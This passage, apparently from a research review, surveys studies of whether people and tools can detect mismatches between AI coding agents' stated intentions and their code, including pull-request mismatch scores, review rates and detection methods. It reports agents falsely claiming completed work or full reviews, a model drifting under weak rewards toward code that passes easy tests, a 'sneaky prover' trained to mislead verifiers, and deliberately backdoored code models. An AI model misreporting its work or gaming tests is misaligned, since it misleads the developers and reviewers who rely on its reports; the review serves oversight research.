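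It's unclear how much the dense code contributed to the difficulty of catching errors. The reward favoured programs that pass easy tests, and reviewers write easy tests, so the trained model's errors would have been harder to catch even in well-organised code. To separate the two causes, the researchers could have rewritten the incorrect programs in a cleaner style without changing their behaviour, and given both versions to reviewers.

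When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model only for programs that passed all the tests, it became more accurate, and its incorrect programs misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the weak reward rather than reinforcement learning in general. A company that trains a coding model on quick human approval is using a weak reward much like the two easy tests in the earlier experiment.

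The researchers also tried to catch the errors with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. A similar probe had been almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On the model trained with the weak reward, their probe did little better than chance. The deliberately trained model writes flawed code in response to a particular trigger, which may leave a distinctive trace in its activity. A model that has drifted towards code that passes easy tests may have no such trace.

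The students compared each program with a problem description, not with a strategy that the model had written. The description was precise, and the official tests determined whether the program met it. A reviewer who checks a program against a stated strategy has the same code to read but often a vaguer text to compare it with. The numbers come from ten students and a small model from 2024, so they aren't an estimate of how often a professional reviewer would miss errors in a current model's code.

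### Do complexity measures predict comprehension?

Experiments on program comprehension give only weak support for using cyclomatic complexity as a warning sign, even though the trained model's programs were both more complex and harder to judge. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) compared 444 evaluations from 63 developers with 121 measures of the code, its documentation and the developers themselves. No single measure captured how well people understood the code. Combinations did somewhat better, but not well enough for practical use.

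In *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics* (2021), Peitek and colleagues had 19 programmers read short pieces of code in a brain scanner. The complexity measures explained their responses only to a limited degree. The length of the code drove their attention, and a larger vocabulary put more load on their working memory.

This slightly supports Halstead effort, which depends partly on the number of distinct operators and operands. But the formula combines this vocabulary count with other counts in a fixed way, and the brain-scanner results provide no evidence for that particular combination.

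Cyclomatic complexity is also problematic because its value depends on how the code is divided. A function with nine decisions has a complexity of 10. Splitting it into three functions with three decisions each gives each function a complexity of 4, which lowers the average from 10 to 4 but raises the total from 10 to 12. The division may well help a reader, as it did in the example from Wen and colleagues, but the score improves only if the tool averages the functions' complexities instead of adding them.

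These results weaken the inference that the Coin Game programs in the open-source game experiments became harder for people to audit. Complexity rose in the Coin Game and fell in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the rise shows only that the Coin Game programs became longer or more branched. Researchers could test whether they also became harder to understand by giving readers programs from the first and last cycles and asking them to predict the next move in a set of positions.

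Complexity might predict a model's errors better than it predicts a person's. SPARC's programs vary enough in length and structure to test this, but the paper reports only the effect of randomness. If models fail mainly on the most complex programs, an auditor could use the complexity score to decide which programs to send to a person.

### Training models to write solutions that others can check

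Another approach is to change the writer instead of testing the reader. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a weaker model could check. The method repeats three steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the helpful prover, earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
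3. A sneaky prover earns rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts, and these give the verifier harder examples to learn from.

During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although nobody had trained the prover on human judgements. They got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same method can produce a model that is good at misleading people.

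A model trained only to get the right answer solved more problems than the helpful prover did, but its solutions were harder for people to check. This is compatible with Wen and colleagues' finding that a reward for full correctness made errors easier to catch, because they compared that reward with a weaker one, while Kirchner and colleagues compared it with a reward for being correct and convincing to the verifier. Rewarding correctness may be better than rewarding a few easy tests and still leave solutions harder to follow than they need to be.

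School mathematics is also an easier case than code. The solution to a word problem is a short argument that a reader can follow from start to finish, but a program has many possible paths, and a clear explanation of one does not explain the others.

### Checkable traces of a program

*Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to reading code. Its method, CodeThinker, trains a model to predict what a program will return and to write out its reasoning in a form that a computer can check.

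One example program in the paper adds the whole numbers below 1,000 and doubles the total. An ordinary explanation describes the whole program and ends with the answer, 999,000. In a CodeThinker trace, the model divides the program into blocks and records the value of every variable after each block, such as 499,500 after the loop and 999,000 after the doubling. An automatic check compares these values with those from a real run.

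The reward discourages guessing because a block earns credit only if its values and those of all earlier blocks are right. If a program has three equally weighted blocks and the model gets the second one wrong, it receives a third of the credit for the blocks, even if the third is right, and none for the final answer. Blocks with higher cyclomatic complexity carry more weight, so the method assumes that such blocks are harder for a model.

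The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with three sets of prediction problems:

| Version of the model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No extra training, ordinary trace | 70.4% |
| No extra training, block-by-block trace | 66.4% |
| CodeReasoner, rewarded for the final answer | 79.2% |
| CodeThinker, rewarded for the working and the answer | 82.6% |

Before training, when both versions of the model saw one worked example first, the checkable format alone lowered accuracy by four points. After training, the model using that format did better than the one rewarded only for its answers, so checkable working doesn't always lower accuracy permanently. But CodeThinker also changes how the model generates its practice attempts, so the format may not account for the whole gain over CodeReasoner.

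These scores can't be compared with SPARC's, because these questions have many possible answers and SPARC's have two. A trace also covers only one input. An auditor could get the same values with certainty by running the program, but would still have to choose inputs that might reveal a departure from the stated strategy. The format may be more useful as a template for explaining strategies, where the writer states what the program should do at each stage and a tool checks every statement.

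### Is code easier to audit than a neural network?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that strategies written as code are "more auditable" by regulators and security teams than strategies hidden in a neural network. SPARC supports part of this, since models could often predict one aspect of a program's behaviour by reading it. But SPARC did not test human readers or compare the programs with neural-network strategies.

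A direct comparison would take a program and a network that play the same way, plant the same departure from a stated strategy in both, and ask reviewers to find it. Testing alone would favor neither, because a tester can run every history of a short game through a network as easily as through a program. Code is easier to audit only when reviewers can tell from reading it which cases matter, as they can with the correct Tit for Two Tats line but not with the table lookup.

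Code that nobody can read may still have another advantage, because a program is better suited to mathematical proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner didn't attempt any proofs, and they leave open whether model-written code can meet a machine-checkable safety standard.

The work of Duclaux and colleagues on proof-based players gives some idea of what such an audit could look like. The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements, and AI agents wrote most of the Lean code. A small program at the core of Lean checks every step, so readers don't have to trust the agents or read all their proofs. They still have to check that the definitions and theorems mean what the researchers intended.

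The players in that work are written in a small language designed for the purpose, which makes them easier to reason about than ordinary Python. If a model described its strategy in words, someone would also have to turn the description into a theorem. That takes a line or two for Tit for Two Tats, but "defect against hostile opponents" would first require a definition of "hostile", and a proof could be valid even if that definition were wrong.

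## Observations of coding agents in use

Coding agents on GitHub often submit *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes with a written description. Public projects contain tens of thousands of pull requests by agents, so researchers can look for mismatches between description and code outside the laboratory. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) scored 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found a high mismatch in 1.7% of them. Studies that check agents' claims more closely find problems far more often.

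### A score for mismatched descriptions

Gong and colleagues used closed pull requests from projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Each pull request received a score from 0 to 1, with lower scores for worse matches:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

- *Scope* is whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed.
- *File type* is whether the kinds of files it mentions, such as tests or documentation, really changed.
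- *Task type* is whether its wording fits the task's label, such as "bug fix" or "feature".

A score below 0.61 counts as a high mismatch. If an agent claims to have added tests but changed no test file, the file-type part of the score can fall to zero, which limits the total to 0.60 and makes it a high mismatch. If only one of the other two parts is zero, the total can still reach 0.70, which is not a high mismatch.

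None of the three parts covers the program's logic. Suppose an agent described Tit for Two Tats but submitted the faulty line from the worked example, which counts every defection since the game began. Its pull request could still score a perfect 1 if the description was of suitable length and named the right files.

To set the threshold, two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. At a threshold of 0.61, 74.2% of the pull requests the score flagged were misaligned (precision), and it flagged 54.8% of all the misaligned ones (recall). These rates fit a sample with 42 misaligned pull requests, in which the score flagged 23 of them and eight others that were not misaligned.

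The true rate of clear mismatches is therefore probably higher than 1.7%. If false alarms and misses were as common in the full set as in the sample, about 300 of the 406 flagged pull requests and about 760 of the 22,841 that passed would be misaligned, a rate of 4.6%. This estimate is rough because the researchers chose the sample of 600 to cover the range of agents, tasks and scores, not at random.

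### Differences between agents

The mismatch rate varied about twentyfold between agents. The last two columns give the share of pull requests that the projects accepted:

| Agent | Pull requests | High mismatch | Accepted, high mismatch | Accepted, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
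| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All | 23,247 | 1.7% | 28.3% | 80.0% |

The difference in overall acceptance, 28.3% against 80.0%, comes mostly from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 high-mismatch pull requests. Projects accepted only eight of those. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%. Gong and colleagues still found that mismatch was associated with rejection after controlling for agent, task type and change size. Claude Code's rate is based on only two pull requests, so it is weak evidence about that agent.

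The researchers also classified by hand 432 pull requests with a partial or complete mismatch. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% had placeholder or generic text. Many of these cases came from the flagged group, so the percentages partly reflect which mismatches the score detects well.

### Unfinished work and later summaries

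An agent may sometimes describe a change that is missing from its pull request because it hasn't started the work, rather than because it failed to implement its strategy. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the pull request contains changes, and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) or phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". Unfinished pull requests could explain much of Copilot's result, since 74.0% of its classified cases claimed missing changes and projects accepted almost none of its high-mismatch pull requests. The paper doesn't report how many pull requests were empty or unfinished.

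The study didn't separate descriptions written before the code from those written after it. Only the earlier ones are stated strategies in the sense used here. A later description is a summary, and a mismatch with the code may mean only that the summary is wrong. An agent can also abandon its plan and then accurately describe the result, in which case its pull request gets a high score despite the gap between plan and program.

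*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compares 33,596 agent pull requests with 6,618 human ones, using a measure of similarity in meaning. Agents' pull request descriptions matched the commits (the individual saved changes) slightly less well than people's did (0.86 against 0.88), but their messages for single commits scored slightly better (0.72 against 0.68). On this coarse measure, agents describe their changes about as well as people do.

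### False claims in agents' work reports

The most detailed evidence comes from the reports agents give when they stop work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 such reports against records of the agents' actions. They took one report per session from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that developers agreed to make public. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported.

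A report can contain many claims, so the rate per claim is lower than the rate per report. The error rates that Yang and colleagues give for their automatic detector imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims used to test it were unfaithful. This category includes errors about what a program does, but also wrong counts, misread test results and code sent to the wrong place.

Some of the false claims do describe a program's behaviour. In a separate part of the study, the researchers classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 71 of them (20.9%), the agent had promised behaviour under some condition that the code didn't handle:

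- An agent raised a service's default search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the serious findings. The search page always requested 100 results, so the new default never applied.
- An agent reported that a function filtered out sessions belonging to the main branch of a project. It had written the filter, and the tests passed. But under one condition the code returned before collecting the list of sessions to exclude, so the filter removed nothing.

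In a third case, an agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create missing database tables, and said the tables would now exist before they were needed. But the routine discarded every instruction it received, because each one began with a comment.

A reviewer who read only the agents' new lines could have missed all three errors, because the search limit was higher, the filter existed and the calls were in place. To find the errors, the reviewer had to follow the program into code that the agent hadn't changed or run it under the right condition. A check of file types, like the one in Gong and colleagues' score, would probably pass all three.

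The 339 claims were identified because a user objected and the agent conceded, so they overrepresent errors that people notice. The 435 reports don't have this problem, but they come from early adopters working on public code.

### Larger counts and newer models

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work, and found 16,118 such episodes. Agents had misreported their own work in 22.58% of these episodes and written faulty code in 17.82%, with some episodes involving both. The figures exclude any false report that the developer believed.

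Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes became less frequent, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. That growth isn't statistically significant within code editors alone or command-line tools alone. Misreporting is more common in command-line sessions, which became more numerous late in the period, so the change in tools may explain part of the trend. Yang and colleagues drew their 339 claims from Tang and colleagues' annotations, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

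For newer models, the closest measurement comes from a test of reviewing code rather than writing it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on reviewing collections of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't look at every file, even though a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count. The final answer was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, falsely claiming a complete review in 52.8% and not mentioning the skipped files in 27.5%.

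These rates are relevant to whether one agent can audit another's code, but they don't measure how often agents misdescribe their own programs. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file.

Developers also track this behaviour in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" in its GPT-5.6 card among the misaligned behaviours in the model's coding traffic. Smyth and colleagues don't quote rates from either company.

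### Complexity and duplication

It is hard to tell whether agents write denser code than people, because people give agents different tasks from the ones they do themselves and some projects use agents far more than others. The choice of comparison group can change the result. Milanese and colleagues (2026) found in *Testing with Coding Agents* that pull requests written with agents changed test code about as often as those written by people across all projects, but more often within individual projects.

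*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), the study with the strongest comparison, followed 806 projects that began using Cursor and 1,380 similar projects that didn't. It compared how the two groups changed over time, so that lasting differences between projects would cancel out. After adoption, code complexity in the Cursor projects was 41.6% higher than the comparison predicted, and an automatic checker gave 30.3% more warnings about possible faults. The 7.0% increase in duplicated lines was not statistically significant.

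Much of the extra complexity came with extra code. In a second model that accounted for each project's growth, using Cursor raised complexity by only about 9%. That figure better indicates whether the code itself became denser. The cognitive complexity score is meant to measure how hard code is to understand, but the comprehension experiments give reason to doubt that any single score does this well. He and colleagues also couldn't tell which lines an agent had written, and most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when agents were much weaker.

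*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,858 pull requests by agents and people in popular Python projects and found almost no difference in the complexity of individual changes. About 15% of file changes in each group affected cyclomatic complexity, and only 11 (five by agents and six by people) scored 10 or more. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an earlier case study of one project in which agents' pull requests changed complexity less often than people's. Neither result rules out the increase that He and colleagues found, because many ordinary changes can add up to a much larger program.

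Huang and colleagues did find more duplication, though only in one project, crewAI. For each of 617 pull requests, they compared every new function with the project's existing functions and recorded how close the nearest match was in meaning. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. The two results are compatible because the Cursor study's duplicated-lines measure detects nearly identical blocks of code and can miss functions that do the same job but are written differently.

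Duplicated code can create a gap between strategy and program even when every function is easy to read. If two functions apply the same rule and an agent corrects only one, the program follows the new strategy in some situations and the old one in others. Yang and colleagues describe a similar failure in which an agent added a drop-down menu to one form and reported that "All changes are in place", but separate controls on the same page still used text boxes.

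There is less evidence on readability. *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (2026) reports that only 0.3% of agents' commits explicitly concern readability. The study searched commit messages for certain words, so this figure measures how often agents mention readability as a goal, not how readable their code is.

### How much of the code people review

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular projects, and signs of human participation in only 15.9%. But the projects that use agents most may review little of anyone's code. In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'.

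The reviews differed more. In the shared projects, 8% of the agents' reviewed pull requests had only human reviewers, compared with 25% of people's reviewed pull requests. About a quarter of human comments on agents' code were instructions to an agent, such as a command to fix an error, compared with less than 2% of those on human code. These records don't include any people who read a pull request without commenting.

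Human review of agents' code has become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,860 projects that had pull requests from both agents and people. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, close to the 14% for pull requests from people.

The reviewer is often the person who started the agent. On average across projects, that person was the only human involved in 40.1% of agent pull requests, and a second person took part in about 25%. For pull requests written by humans, the author was the only person involved in 21.5%, and a second person took part in about 48%. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the person who started the agent could count either as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work. This person knows what they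 asked for, which helps them find a gap between strategy and code, but they may have already read and believed the agent's account.

Reviewers also discuss agents' code differently. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that 31% of human reviewers' comments on human-written code are about understanding it, compared with 17% on agent-written code. The agents' code may be clearer, or reviewers may be less inclined to ask an agent what it meant. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code, so a smaller share of comments about understanding doesn't necessarily make review quicker.

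These counts don't show whether reviewers compared the description with the program's behaviour, or whether they would have caught a mismatch if they had. Students in the controlled review experiment often missed errors. Code may also change soon after a review. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, functions and other named elements added by agents disappeared after a median of 3 days, compared with 34 days for those added by people.

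The amount of code to check is also growing. *Beyond Code*, a report on an expert workshop (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), concludes that AI systems produce code faster than people can audit it. This conclusion is the participants' judgement rather than a measurement. As an example of the scale, Infobae reported in October 2026 that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions that September.

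## Tests of methods for detecting and measuring the gap

Few reviewers have time to work out by hand what every program does, so researchers have built methods that do part of the comparison. One method runs the program on sample histories and measures the disagreement rate directly. Other methods compare several programs written from one description, turn the code back into words, ask a model for a verdict, or prove that the program meets a formal statement. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on users' requests and benchmark problems, not on strategies a model wrote for itself, so the published error rates are only a rough guide to how often each method would miss an intent-implementation gap.

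### Running the program on sampled histories

To estimate the disagreement rate, a tester can draw a random sample of histories, work out which move the stated strategy calls for after each one, and run the program to see which move it makes. The estimate is the share of histories where the two moves differ. Willis and colleagues' behavioural fingerprint could supply the program's moves.

A small sample can easily miss a rare fault. If the program disagrees with the strategy on a fraction *p* of histories, the probability that *n* independent random histories all fail to show the disagreement is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 2% disagreement rate and 50 tests, this probability is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. The tester needs 149 tests to bring it below 5%.

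When all *n* tests match, the same formula gives the strongest conclusion the result supports, a 95% upper bound on *p*. This bound is the value of *p* at which *n* matches would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*.

| Tests, all matching | 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate | Chance of missing a 2% rate |
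|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 36% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | practically zero |

The bound applies only to the kind of opponent the tester sampled. The faulty Tit for Two Tats line, which counts all defections instead of looking for two in a row, goes wrong on 74% of ten-move histories if the opponent chooses each move by coin toss. Three such histories would expose the fault with 98% probability. If the opponent defects one time in twenty, the failure rate drops to about 8%, and the tester needs 35 histories for a 95% chance of finding the fault. A tester who has read the strategy can find it faster by choosing histories that almost meet the rule's condition, such as two defections with a cooperation between them, but hand-picked histories don't give an estimate of the failure rate.

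Moves from the same match aren't independent tests either. Once the faulty program has switched to permanent defection, it can go wrong in every later round, so 50 matches of ten rounds provide much less evidence than 500 separate tests. In a game this short, checking every history is also better than random sampling. A fault that affects only one of the 1,024 ten-move histories would take about 3,070 random tests to find with 95% probability, three times as many as checking every history once.

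The predicted moves can also be wrong. Suppose the program disagrees with the strategy on 2% of histories, and the person or model predicting the moves makes independent mistakes on 5%. If there are only two possible moves, a wrong prediction matches a wrong move, so the comparison misses that disagreement. The measured rate is then 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.8%, more than three times the true rate. Someone has to recheck the mismatches before attributing them to the program. Rechecking won't settle whether the program is wrong if the strategy uses a vague word such as "hostile".

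### When one model writes the code and the tests

Asking the model to write the tests saves labour, but the model may make the same mistake twice. If it takes "two defections in a row" to mean "two defections so far", it will write the faulty line, and it may also write a test that expects a defection after D C D, which the faulty program will pass. More tests based on the same misreading won't help, because the 3/*n* bound assumes that the expected moves are right. The risk is greater if the model can see its code while writing the tests, because it can then copy the expected moves from what the code does.

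Giving two models the same interpretation of a text can inflate agreement between their outputs. Maji (2026) tested this on clinical trials in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*. One model turned the numerical limits on who can join a trial into a formal condition, and another wrote a method that decides whether a patient qualifies. A verifier then checked whether the method always gave the answer the condition required. When both models started from the same list of extracted facts, the check succeeded at the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. When each read the original text separately, with GPT-4.1 mini in both roles, it succeeded for only 54 of 91 (59.3%).

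The success rate in the first set-up is therefore weak evidence of whether the list was right. The 59.3% may exaggerate how often a model contradicts itself, because one role was told to extract the literal limits and the other to extract the limits implied by the clinical purpose. Newer models didn't agree more often. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini agreed on 34.4% of 96 documents and extracted incompatible limits on 42.7%.

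When a model has stated its strategy, this suggests writing the tests in a fresh session that has the description but not the code. Such tests are more likely to expose a mistake, but many of the mismatches will be differences of interpretation that somebody has to resolve.

### Asking about inputs on which programs differ

A person can resolve such differences quickly if the questions are well chosen. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a system called TiCoder for this purpose. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests from one description, and TiCoder runs every test on every candidate. It then shows the user the test that splits the candidates most evenly. If *a* candidates pass a test and *b* fail it, the test's score is

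min(*a*, *b*) / max(*a*, *b*)

A test that splits the candidates evenly scores 1, and a test on which they all agree scores 0. The user says whether the test's expected result is right, and TiCoder discards every candidate that conflicts with the answer.

Suppose a model writes three candidates for Tit for Two Tats: the correct line, the faulty line, and a version that defects permanently after two defections in a row. All three defect after C D D, so that history scores 0. Only the faulty line defects after D C D, and only the correct line cooperates after D D C, so both histories score 1/2. A user who answers "cooperate" to both is left with only the correct program.

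Fakhoury and colleagues tested the method with 15 Python programmers, six from industry and nine from universities. In each of three tasks, the participants had to decide which of several suggested programs, if any, was correct. In one task, they were given a plain list of five programs. In another, they first judged whether two tests were right. In the remaining task, they had to supply the expected output of each test themselves.

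| | Plain list | Judging tests | Supplying outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluations | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time per task | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time are not. Mistakes were easier to make when people had to supply the output themselves. In one task, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to give the answer themselves wrote 3. After a wrong answer like this, TiCoder discards every correct program.

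The experiment also favoured TiCoder because the researchers chose the programs and tests in advance so that each test would eliminate one or two of the five suggestions, and one suggestion was always correct. In a larger simulation, a reference solution answered in place of real users, who would sometimes answer wrongly. Within five questions, the share of first-choice programs that were correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average.

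TiCoder can't find an error that all the candidates share, because no test separates them. Such errors may be common when one model writes every candidate. In the DevIntent experiment, Claude's solutions to a problem nearly always either all passed or all failed the hidden tests. Candidates from different models might differ more, though they can also misread a problem in the same way.

### Explaining a program and rebuilding it

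Another approach works from a single program and measures how well a model can put it into words. Bashir and colleagues call their measure the LINT score, short for LLM-based interpretability. One copy of GPT-4 explains the program in ordinary language, and a second copy writes a new program from the explanation alone. A third copy rejects explanations that contain programming jargon, so that the first can't simply dictate the code. For a set Π of *n* programs, the score is

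LINT(Π, B) = (1/*n*) × Σ B(π, R(E(π)))

E(π) is the explanation of program π, R rebuilds a program from that explanation, and B measures how similarly the two programs behave, from 0 to 1. The sum runs over all programs in the set. Because the models' output varies, the researchers rebuilt each program five times and kept the best result.

One test of the score used programs that people had deliberately made hard to read. On ten C programming tasks, such as sorting and computing factorials, ordinary programs scored 1.0 and winning entries from the International Obfuscated C Code Contest scored 0.0. These are extreme cases, so the perfect separation doesn't show that the score can rank programs that are moderately hard to read.

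A second experiment used programs that play MicroRTS, a real-time strategy game, and made them harder to read by adding lines that have no effect. The table gives the share of moves on which the rebuilt program matched the original:

| Programs | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 found by a search algorithm | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| 10 written by people | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

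The score fell as the clutter grew, although the programs' behaviour stayed the same. Picking a different program at random from the algorithm's collection gave a match of 0.733, so at a score of 0.732 the explanation added nothing to what any program for the same map would get right.

No human readers took part, so the results depend on the assumption that obfuscated code is harder for people to understand in the way it was for GPT-4. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that a model may know more about strategy games than a beginner, or less about an unusual programming language. A current model might rebuild code that no person could follow. The researchers also warn against training a system to raise the score, because the explainer could learn to hide the code in its explanation.

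A more basic limitation for measuring intent-implementation gaps is that LINT never uses the stated strategy. It compares the program with a version that a second model rebuilds from an explanation of the program. The faulty Tit for Two Tats line would probably score 1.0, because "defect once the opponent has defected twice" is easy to explain and rebuild. The score would come closer to measuring the gap if the second model worked from the stated strategy instead.

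A low score can also come from errors in the translation. *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (2026) deliberately uses this weakness by having a model describe a program and rewrite it from that description, then using the resulting altered programs for testing. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) cautions that a successful round trip isn't always reliable evidence that the first translation was correct.

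The tool *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) checks a specification, a precise, checkable statement of what a program should do, against a requirement in English. It translates only from the specification to English, not back. One model describes the specification without seeing the requirement, and another compares that description with the requirement. In one example, the requirement is to remove the first element of a list. The first model describes the specification as keeping "all elements except the last one", and the second identifies the conflict.

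The first model must not see the requirement, because a reader who knows it tends to read it into the code. When the researchers showed the model the requirement, claimcheck caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the faulty specifications. They tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs in four formal languages. About a third of the specifications were rewrites that preserved the meaning, so a judge couldn't succeed by rejecting everything that looked edited.

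With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, claimcheck's accuracy, averaged over faithful and faulty pairs, was between 88% and 93% depending on the language. When the same model was shown both texts and asked a single question, with the same advice on what to look for, its accuracy was 83% to 89%. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. In one language, Lean, claimcheck caught fewer faulty specifications than the single question (88% against 96%). The benefit also depends on the judge. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, accuracy in every language differed by no more than one percentage point between the single question and a version of claimcheck that also showed the judge the specification.

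The same procedure could compare a model's program with its stated strategy, but Amster and colleagues tested it only on short specifications. A blind description of a 300-line program would have to omit some details, and the gap might be in those details.

### Asking a model to judge the code

A simpler method is to show a model the text and the code and ask whether they match. Unlike the mismatch score for pull requests, which ignores program logic, this method can in principle detect that a line counts all defections instead of the last two. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) tested it with solutions known to be correct. On the HumanEval benchmark, GPT-4o classified only 52.4% of them as correct. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a repair, the figure fell to 11.0%.

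Jin and Chen think that asking for a repair makes the model assume there is something to repair. A different prompt had the model summarise what the text required and what the code did, then compare the two. With this prompt GPT-4o recognised 85.4% of the correct solutions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 78.0%. But every program in the experiment was correct, so a judge that approved everything would have scored 100%. GPT-4o's higher score could mean that it had become more accurate or merely more lenient.

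In their follow-up, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) added a buggy version of each program. When asked only for a yes or no, GPT-4o accepted 2.4% of the buggy HumanEval programs and rejected 26.2% of the correct ones. When it also had to explain its answer, it accepted none of the buggy programs but rejected 58.5% of the correct ones. A request for a repair raised that rejection rate to 73.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate for correct programs rose less, from 26.2% to 36.0%. On QuixBugs, a collection of algorithms with known defects, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 22.5% of the buggy programs.

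False alarms on this scale matter most when gaps are rare. If 10 of every 100 programs contained a gap, GPT-4o at its yes-or-no rates would reject nearly all of those 10, but also about 24 of the 90 correct programs, so about seven in ten rejections would be mistaken. These rates also vary between experiments. In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the correct HumanEval programs when asked much the same question.

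The explanations can help filter out false alarms. In 48.2% of the mistaken rejections, the explanation cited a nonexistent logic error, often without an input that would reveal it, and in another 14.1% it cited a nonexistent requirement. A reviewer can ask for a failing input and run the program on it. Jin and Chen propose a similar filter that checks the judge's objection automatically by running both the original program and the model's repair on tests.

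Newer models are not always better judges. In experiments by Amster and colleagues, asking a single question gave an average accuracy of 91% to 95% with Gemini 3.7 Flash but only 61% to 69% with GPT-5.6 Luna, where guessing would give 50%. The models judged specifications rather than programs, but the spread is wide enough to justify testing a model judge on programs with known gaps and on correct programs before relying on it.

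### Translating code into structured English

When a model's explanation of code can't be trusted, fixed rules can do most of the translation. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents VLP, a method that turns Python into a restricted form of English. Rules translate the conditions, loops and calculations, and a model supplies wording only where the rules would produce something unreadable, mainly for calls to library functions. The faulty line would become something like "if the opponent's defections are at least 2, defect; otherwise cooperate". A reader comparing this with the stated strategy can see that "in a row" is missing.

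VLP breaks the request and the translated code into small pieces, links pieces that concern the same behaviour, and has a model look for conflicts, missing steps and unrequested steps. It then asks the user about the suspicious passages, so the user doesn't have to read the whole translation. After the user settles these questions and a model repairs the code, a checker searches for inputs that make the code violate the properties the user approved.

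Before building the system, Yuan and colleagues examined about 200 bugs from each of two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. In the structured English, 82% of DeepSeek's bugs and 83% of Claude's were visible. The remaining bugs involved details such as how a library function handles its inputs, which a reader without Python experience could hardly judge. Between 44% and 47% of the visible bugs arose because the request left something open, so they reflect a gap between the request and the strategy. The study doesn't measure how often the models departed from their own strategies.

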